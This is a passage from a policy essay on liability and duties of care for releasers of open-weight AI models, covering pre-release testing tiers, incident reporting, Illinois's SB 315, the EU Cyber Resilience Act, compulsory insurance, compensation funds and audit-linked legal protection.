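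The model's dangerous abilities should therefore determine how much care its release requires, while the releaser's resources should affect how it provides that care. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that each organisation take on the tasks for which it has enough information and ability, or has much more of them than others in the chain. A student who fine-tunes Kimi K3 to write poems could then rely on Moonshot to test the model's biological knowledge, but Moonshot couldn't leave those tests to the student.

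Lack of money shouldn't excuse releasing a dangerous model. A small laboratory that can't afford to test such a model could host it with limited access, find a partner to test it, or leave it unpublished.

| Release | Reasonable care before publication | What a court could examine |
|---|---|---|
| A student's poetry model, built on someone else's weights | Name the original model, describe the changes, and check that ordinary refusals still work | The model's page and a saved test result |
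| A university's general model, well below the best open ones | Run standard public tests on the original and on an altered copy; compare the results with existing models | Test files and a short written decision |
| A company's model close to the frontier | Filter the training data where this works; test altered copies, with outside testers; set limits in advance; release in stages | Filter records, outside reports, the limits and the dates of each stage |
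| The first open model with a serious new dangerous ability | All of the above and an independent audit; keep the weights back if the results exceed the limits | The audit and the reasons for publishing |
| Anyone's copy of a powerful model with its refusals removed | Treat it as a new release of a dangerous model, whoever publishes it | What the publisher knew and whether it tested the copy |

The last row would cover the stranger in the clinic case, but only if he could be found. The court would consider whether the original company had tested an altered copy, set a limit and given defenders a chance to prepare. If the company had done all three properly, it would owe the patient nothing in negligence. Publishing an accurate warning would, on its own, meet only a small part of its duty.

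Releasers should keep a record of decisions that involved a real choice, because courts will often have to judge them. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to document which precautions they considered and why they chose as they did, and to leave details that would help attackers out of the public version. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that, under the principle of proportionality, a regulator choosing between two equally effective tests should require the less burdensome one. Researchers rarely know yet which tests are equally effective, because they would have to record and compare the costs and results of each to find out.

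### Whether such duties favour large firms

Small developers will object that only large firms can afford these duties. OpenAI could imitate an attacker who had $1 million of computing because it already had the staff, chips and training software, but a laboratory with a total budget of $2 million could not do the same. If the law demanded this of everyone, small laboratories would stop publishing weights, and companies that sell access to closed models would be among those to benefit.

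The objection is right about a uniform rule, but under a scaled one the expensive duties apply mainly to models near the frontier, whose developers have usually spent far more on training than they would on testing. Some costs also shrink with the size of the training budget. Filtering that uses 1% of that budget costs $1 million on a $100 million model and $1,000 on a $100,000 one. A vague duty of care would probably favour large firms more, because they can afford lawyers to argue about what it means. A student or a university would be better protected by a short list of tests that is enough to meet the duty for a low-risk release.

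Testing is a heavier financial burden for a small company that turns someone else's model into a much more dangerous one. It may have spent $50,000 on fine-tuning and face a testing bill several times as large. The tests are still worth doing, because the danger to a bystander is the same as if a rich company had published the model. Governments could run them for small releasers at public expense, since the public receives most of the benefit when a useful model is found fit for release.

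## Duties after publication, insurance and protection tied to audits

A releaser can't recall its weights, but it can still listen to people who find faults, publish corrections and warn likely victims. These steps cost little compared with testing a frontier model. How much harm they prevent depends mostly on other people, because every old copy keeps working.

### What a releaser can still do

A pharmacist who notices that a model confuses micrograms with milligrams needs somewhere to report the fault, so the releaser should keep a contact address and have someone read the reports. From January 2027, SB 315, which the Illinois General Assembly passed in 2026, will require frontier developers to publish a means of contact with each new model. After confirming the fault, the releaser can issue a corrected version and publish a notice.

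Suppose the fault would cause $4 million of harm over the model's life, all of which users acting in good faith could prevent. (All figures here are invented.) A quarter of the harm happens before the correction is ready. Users responsible for 60% of the remaining harm install the correction, and it works 90% of the time, so it prevents about $1.6 million of harm. Without a contact address, the report might arrive only after half the harm had happened, and the correction would prevent $1.1 million. With an address but no notice, perhaps only 20% would install the correction, and it would prevent $0.5 million.

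Notifying users of a fault is therefore worth some effort. A releaser can offer a mailing list, and a hosting site could alert the accounts that downloaded the faulty version.

A correction does not stop deliberate misuse, because someone intent on misuse will keep the old copy. The releaser can ask a host to remove a dangerous derivative. But if the releaser used the MIT or Apache licence, it has already permitted anyone to alter and republish the model, so it cannot require removal, and the host decides under its own rules. Suppose one derivative would cause $500,000 of harm. If the host removes it after 40% of its expected downloads, and half of the remaining users find another copy, removal prevents about 30% of the harm, or $150,000.

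Reporting serious incidents may achieve more, because it can help the targets without changing the copies of the model that people have already downloaded. If a releaser reports that intruders are using its model against one brand of old clinic software, a government agency can tell clinics to update that software. If the misuse would cause $5 million of harm and the warning protects a tenth of the targets, it prevents $500,000 of that harm.

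It is difficult for a releaser to learn about incidents at all. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect methods, such as studying abuse of comparable hosted models, watching derivatives on public sites and sharing early warnings with other developers. They accept that these methods can reveal types of misuse but won't show the releaser everything that happens.

The Illinois act gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A catastrophe counts only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, so the break-in at the clinic would not qualify. The definition of an incident also covers unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but this hardly applies to a model whose licence lets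 anyone modify it. Members of the public can also file reports, and with open weights they may know about an incident before the releaser does. In the European Union, providers of open models with systemic risk already have to track and report serious incidents.

Records help investigators and courts after harm occurs, though they don't directly prevent it. A releaser should keep the exact files it published, its test results, the complaints it received and its replies to them. Illinois will require large developers to keep each full audit report for as long as a model is deployed, plus five years. Publishing weights counts as deployment, so it is unclear when an open model stops being deployed.

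In this example, the measures together prevent about $2.3 million of harm. The earlier $1 million precaution, taken before publication, would prevent $5 million.

### Light duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

European law already sets light duties for people who give software away. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and connected devices. It places full duties on manufacturers, who sell a product or otherwise make money from it. It places much lighter duties on an "open-source software steward", an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it viable.

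A steward must write a security policy that encourages developers to handle vulnerabilities properly and share what they learn. It must cooperate with regulators on request. It must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities, to the extent that it is involved in developing the software, and severe incidents affecting the systems it provides for development. The European Commission notes that stewards face no administrative fines for breaking the act.

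None of these steward duties applies yet. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, but the *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives 11 December 2027 as the start date for stewards' reporting. Most of the act's other obligations start the same day.

It is doubtful that a releaser of weights could be a steward, because the act, like the Product Liability Directive, defines open-source software by its source code and so may not cover open weights. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises guidance that the Commission adopted in July. Under that guidance, free software can still count as commercial if it earns its maker money through other products or services. The free "community version" of a paid product does not count as commercial, and a company that offers both is a steward for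 the free one. Moonshot sells hosting, so it could argue for either status. A student who publishes a free model as an individual falls outside the act.

The regime also has a different purpose, which is to deal with weaknesses in the software itself. In the clinic case, however, the model worked exactly as the intruder wanted, and the weakness he exploited was in the clinic's software. A similar rule for weights would have to require releasers to report evidence that their model, or a derivative of it, had helped cause serious harm.

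Slater cites the steward regime as an example of fitting duties to each party's role. It is a sensible starting point for a university or a foundation, which may do the work without a threat of fines, but a company racing its competitors has less reason to. Under the act, someone who substantially modifies a product takes on a manufacturer's duties only if they supply it commercially, so those duties would not apply to someone who posts an altered model for free.

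The act's most useful idea for open weights may be the voluntary programmes that the Commission can set up for developers, users or outsiders to assess the security of open-source software. Manufacturers have to check the components they build into their products, so they have a reason to pay for such an assessment. If ten medical software firms use the same open model, they could share a $200,000 assessment for $20,000 each.

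### Compulsory insurance

Liability insurance pays when the releaser owes damages, so it would help victims who win in court and then find that the releaser has no money. In the earlier example, a releaser paid for about 10% of the harm from misuse and 31% of the harm from accidents. If every winning victim could collect, those shares would rise only to 12% and 34%. The patient in the clinic case would probably lose the lawsuit and so get nothing from the insurer.

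A legislature could limit compulsory insurance to models with dangerous abilities, so that a student releasing a poetry model wouldn't need it. Hosting sites could ask for proof of insurance before accepting a powerful model. Some foreign releasers would then have to insure their models, though others would publish the files elsewhere.

The next problem is the price. In simple terms:

**Annual premium = chance of a claim × average payout + the insurer's costs and profit**

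Car insurers can estimate the first two numbers from millions of past accidents. Insurers have few, if any, injury claims against open releasers to learn from, so they would have to start with test results, expert estimates and claims from related fields such as computer security. They would also limit the payout.

If a policy pays up to $20 million and experts put the yearly chance of a full claim between 0.2% and 2%, the expected yearly payout is between $40,000 and $400,000. An insurer worried about the higher figure might charge $500,000 a year, which is more than 12 times the expected payout for a releaser at the low end of that range.

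Experience would narrow the range. If the insurer covered 50 similar releasers for four years without a claim, an annual risk of 2% would look very unlikely, because the chance of no claims at that risk is less than 2% (0.98²⁰⁰). But four years covers several generations of models, and a clean record for old models is weak evidence about the next generation. The calculation also assumes that claims against different releasers are independent, whereas a flaw in a popular base model could lead to claims against the releasers of many derivatives at once.

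Insurers could encourage precautions without a regulator by offering discounts to releasers that take them, but an insurer will discount only as much as it expects to save on claims. If victims recover only 10% of the harm, that saving is too small to pay for the $1 million precaution, so insurance has the same weakness here as the liability it covers.

Some insurers are moving away from AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Specialist insurers sell narrower policies. Armilla launched one in 2025, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for businesses whose AI tools make costly mistakes. It pays if the tool performs worse than an initial assessment predicted. This suits the medical software firm, whose tool has a measurable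 error rate, but it doesn't help a releaser sued over a stranger's break-in.

If developers must have insurance to release model weights and no insurer will sell it, the requirement becomes a ban on release. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the American policy researcher Dean Ball describes a precedent from the 1980s, when uncertainty about liability left vaccine and aircraft makers, day-care providers and town governments unable to afford insurance, and sometimes unable to get it at all. A government that made insurance compulsory might have to provide it as a last resort.

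### A compensation fund and a cap on liability

A fund could pay victims without a lawsuit. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money awarded in American injury litigation, but about 85% under the federal programme for people injured by vaccines. If ten large releasers each paid $5 million a year into an AI fund as efficient as the vaccine programme, it could compensate about 210 people a year who each lost $200,000, like the patient in the clinic case. The same money would compensate 125 people through the courts.

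The vaccine programme can identify its claimants fairly easily because they have records of their injections and it publishes a list of recognised injuries. An AI fund would have to decide how much a model must contribute to a harm before the victim qualifies. The patient might be unable to prove that the intruder used a model at all unless the police found the intruder's computer. If they did, the patient would not have to show whose weights the intruder had used or that anyone had been careless, which is a large advantage for people harmed by derivative models that nobody can trace.

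Deciding what each releaser should pay is also hard. A charge per download would be easy to avoid, since people can copy the files from one another. A charge based on revenue would be easier to collect, but it has little to do with how dangerous a company's models are, and companies without an American business may not pay it. A flat charge gives releasers no reason to be more careful. The fund could sue careless releasers to recover what it had paid out, but even with better lawyers than the victims have, it would face most of the same obstacles.

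A cap limits what a releaser can owe after a disaster, which makes insurance easier to sell. It also weakens the incentive to take precautions, just as a shortage of money does. In the earlier example of a possible $100 million disaster, a cap below $20 million would remove the financial reason to take the $1 million precaution, even if victims always won in court.

American nuclear law combines all of these measures. Each large plant must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If the damage from an accident exceeds that amount, the operators of all the plants contribute to a shared pool, and the law caps the total at roughly $16 billion. The scheme works partly because every plant has a federal licence and reactors cannot be copied and distributed as model weights can. A similar scheme for open models would cover the large companies that a government can identify, but anonymous publishers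 of altered models would pay nothing, and their models might cause much of the harm.

### Ball's exchange of certification for protection

Ball proposes that developers earn protection from some lawsuits by meeting safety and security standards. A government commission would license private bodies to set the standards. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would certify them and audit them every year. Victims could not sue a certified developer for harm that other people caused by misusing its model. The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew its certificate.

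Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company that carried the call, and Ball thinks a company that supplies intelligence should not have to pay for everything people do with it. The comparison has limits for open weights, because the developer can't cut off a fraudster as a phone company can. Ball also notes that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in America, so he wants developers to meet a standard in exchange for protection.

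Immunity tied to an audit could be a much better bargain than immunity for disclosure. Suppose misuse of a model would cause $10 million of harm, and victims would recover 10% of it. The releaser expects to pay $1 million in damages and $600,000 in legal costs. A $1 million precaution would halve the harm, the damages and the legal costs, but it would save the releaser only $800,000, so the releaser doesn't take it. Now suppose an audit certificate gives immunity but requires the precaution and $300,000 in fees. The releaser spends $1.3 million to avoid $1.6 million in damages and legal costs, and the harm falls to $5 million. Victims can no longer recover anything, but their uncompensated losses fall from $9 million to $5 million.

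Releasers have little reason to accept the bargain if they expect to pay little in lawsuits. If victims would recover only 2% of the harm, and legal costs fell in proportion, the releaser would face $320,000 of liability and would have no reason to spend $1.3 million to avoid it. Because claims over the misuse of open models are hard to win, the releasers that most need an incentive may ignore the bargain. Ball expects a certificate to have other benefits, especially in selling to companies in regulated industries. Those benefits could attract IBM, but probably not a group that publishes weights and has no customers.

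The protection at least covers the right claims, those over misuse, where lawsuits against open releasers rarely have much chance. It should still allow the claim of the child who got an overdose from medical software, because nobody misused the model. The RISE Act would instead block claims over errors but not over attacks.

Ball also suggests weaker versions, in which full protection would apply only to smaller harms, such as incidents with less than $500 million of property damage. SB 3444, by contrast, would protect developers only when the harm was enormous. Above Ball's limit, the protection could disappear or become a rebuttable presumption, meaning the court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care until the victim proved otherwise. A legislature could also use the presumption for harms of every size, though Ball expects that some developers would then stay out of the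 scheme.

The victim in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so this presumption would change little unless the law also specified what evidence could defeat it. A demanding rule might require clear and convincing evidence instead of the usual balance of probabilities. A more moderate rule could let the victim defeat the presumption by showing that the company had hidden a test result from its auditor or broken the certified standard. The moderate rule seems better for open weights, because it would spare a careful releaser from arguing about every possible precaution and still let a victim look for evidence of a false or careless certification.

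### The Illinois audits

Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits without offering any protection in return. The audits apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI but require no independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

The auditor must have relevant expertise and see the unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The report must describe any material departures from the act's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

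These independence rules are strong, but the standard the auditor applies could be weak. Each developer writes its own safety framework, and the auditor checks whether the company has followed it and met the act's other requirements. A company that set lax limits and kept to them could pass. Under Ball's proposal, the private bodies would write the technical standards, so the public could learn more about safety from a certificate.

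In a lawsuit, a company could show the jury its audit report as evidence of care, and a victim could use a bad report against the company. The table compares the proposals by their effect on two victims.

| Measure | The patient whose records the intruder posted | The child who got an overdose |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Gets nothing without winning the lawsuit | Can collect after winning, even if the releaser is broke |
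| Compensation fund | Gets paid if an open model played a large enough part | Gets paid if the fund covers accidents |
| Cap on liability | No effect, because the loss is far below any likely cap | Probably no effect |
| Ball's full protection | Can't sue a certified releaser, unless it was at least grossly negligent | Can still sue |
| Rebuttable presumption | Can sue, but has more to prove | Can probably sue as before |
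| Illinois audit | Can sue as before and use the audit report as evidence | Same |

### Certifying a model that other people will change

An auditor can identify the exact files that a company plans to publish, check how the company tested altered copies, and confirm that the results were within limits set in advance, but can't certify how every future derivative will behave. The certificate would therefore cover the decision to publish, and it would stay valid after someone altered the model. Otherwise it would be worthless, because someone will always alter the model. Anyone who published a derivative would need their own certificate to get the same protection.

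Open weights need a separate standard because an open releaser can apply only some of the safeguards Ball lists. It can check its training data for hidden weaknesses, give the government early access to test the model, and publish information about risks, but it can't monitor use or guarantee that its safeguards will stay in place. Ball recognises this and suggests that open models could have their own standards.

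He also warns that any liability rule could amount to strict liability for open models, since a developer can always protect a closed model better. This overstates the danger somewhat, because a court judging negligence can weigh the benefits of openness. But a jury might still decide that the company should have kept the weights closed and hosted the model. With an agreed standard for open releases, a careful company would know in advance how much testing was enough, which may be more useful to it than the immunity.

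The timing of audits matters more for open weights than for hosted models because an open release can't be undone. Ball's audits and the Illinois ones are both annual, so a company could publish a model eleven months before an auditor looks at its work. Ball prefers to regulate companies instead of individual models, partly because developers now update models almost weekly. For open weights, an auditor would have to examine the company and also check each major release before the weights are published.

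Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access to a model's weights and internal workings, but they call for outside audits mainly when an open model would exceed the best closed ones. Models at or below that level would get lighter checks. Open models currently trail the best closed ones by some months, so hardly any release would need an outside audit under that rule. A better rule would require one for the first open model with a particular dangerous ability.

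### Lenient auditors and outdated standards

A private body that earns its income from developers has a reason to be lenient with them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and their factories polluted less.

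The Illinois act stops a developer from paying for a particular result, but the developer still picks the auditor, who may want to be hired again the following year. A state agency could assign auditors instead, but it would need enough to choose from, and few people have the expertise. Morrison Foerster already advises developers to look for possible auditors before 2028.

Under Ball's proposal, the government can revoke the licence of a private certifier it finds negligent, and every developer that body certified then loses protection. This severe penalty is meant to discourage companies from sharing a lenient certifier with reckless competitors. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $2 million a year, and the developer's protection is worth $10 million. The penalty then works only if the developer thinks the yearly chance of revocation is above 20%. Officials might hesitate to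 strip protection from half the industry, and developers would take that into account when estimating the chance.

Revocation also works differently for open weights. A host that loses its protection can restrict its model the same day, while a releaser can't withdraw copies and would stay exposed to claims over them, even if it lost protection because of another company's misconduct. But if past releases always kept their protection, revocation would be a much weaker threat. A reasonable compromise would let a releaser keep its protection for past releases unless it had deceived the certifier or known that the checks were inadequate.

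Standards can go out of date even when auditors are honest. Ball notes that many legal thresholds failed to capture the first reasoning models, although these were plainly at the frontier. A safety standard could fail in the same way if someone found a cheap new method of restoring knowledge that a developer had filtered out. It would be unfair to punish the developer for not knowing about the method when it published its model, but just as wrong to protect its next release under the old standard.

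Certifiers could therefore give each standard an expiry date, perhaps six months after adoption. The Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act usefully requires manufacturers, as Orrick explains, to review whether new threats call for different tests instead of simply repeating the same ones at intervals. A law could also make protection depend on what the releaser does after publication. If a certified company learned that intruders were using its model against clinics and told nobody, it would lose protection for the break-ins that followed.
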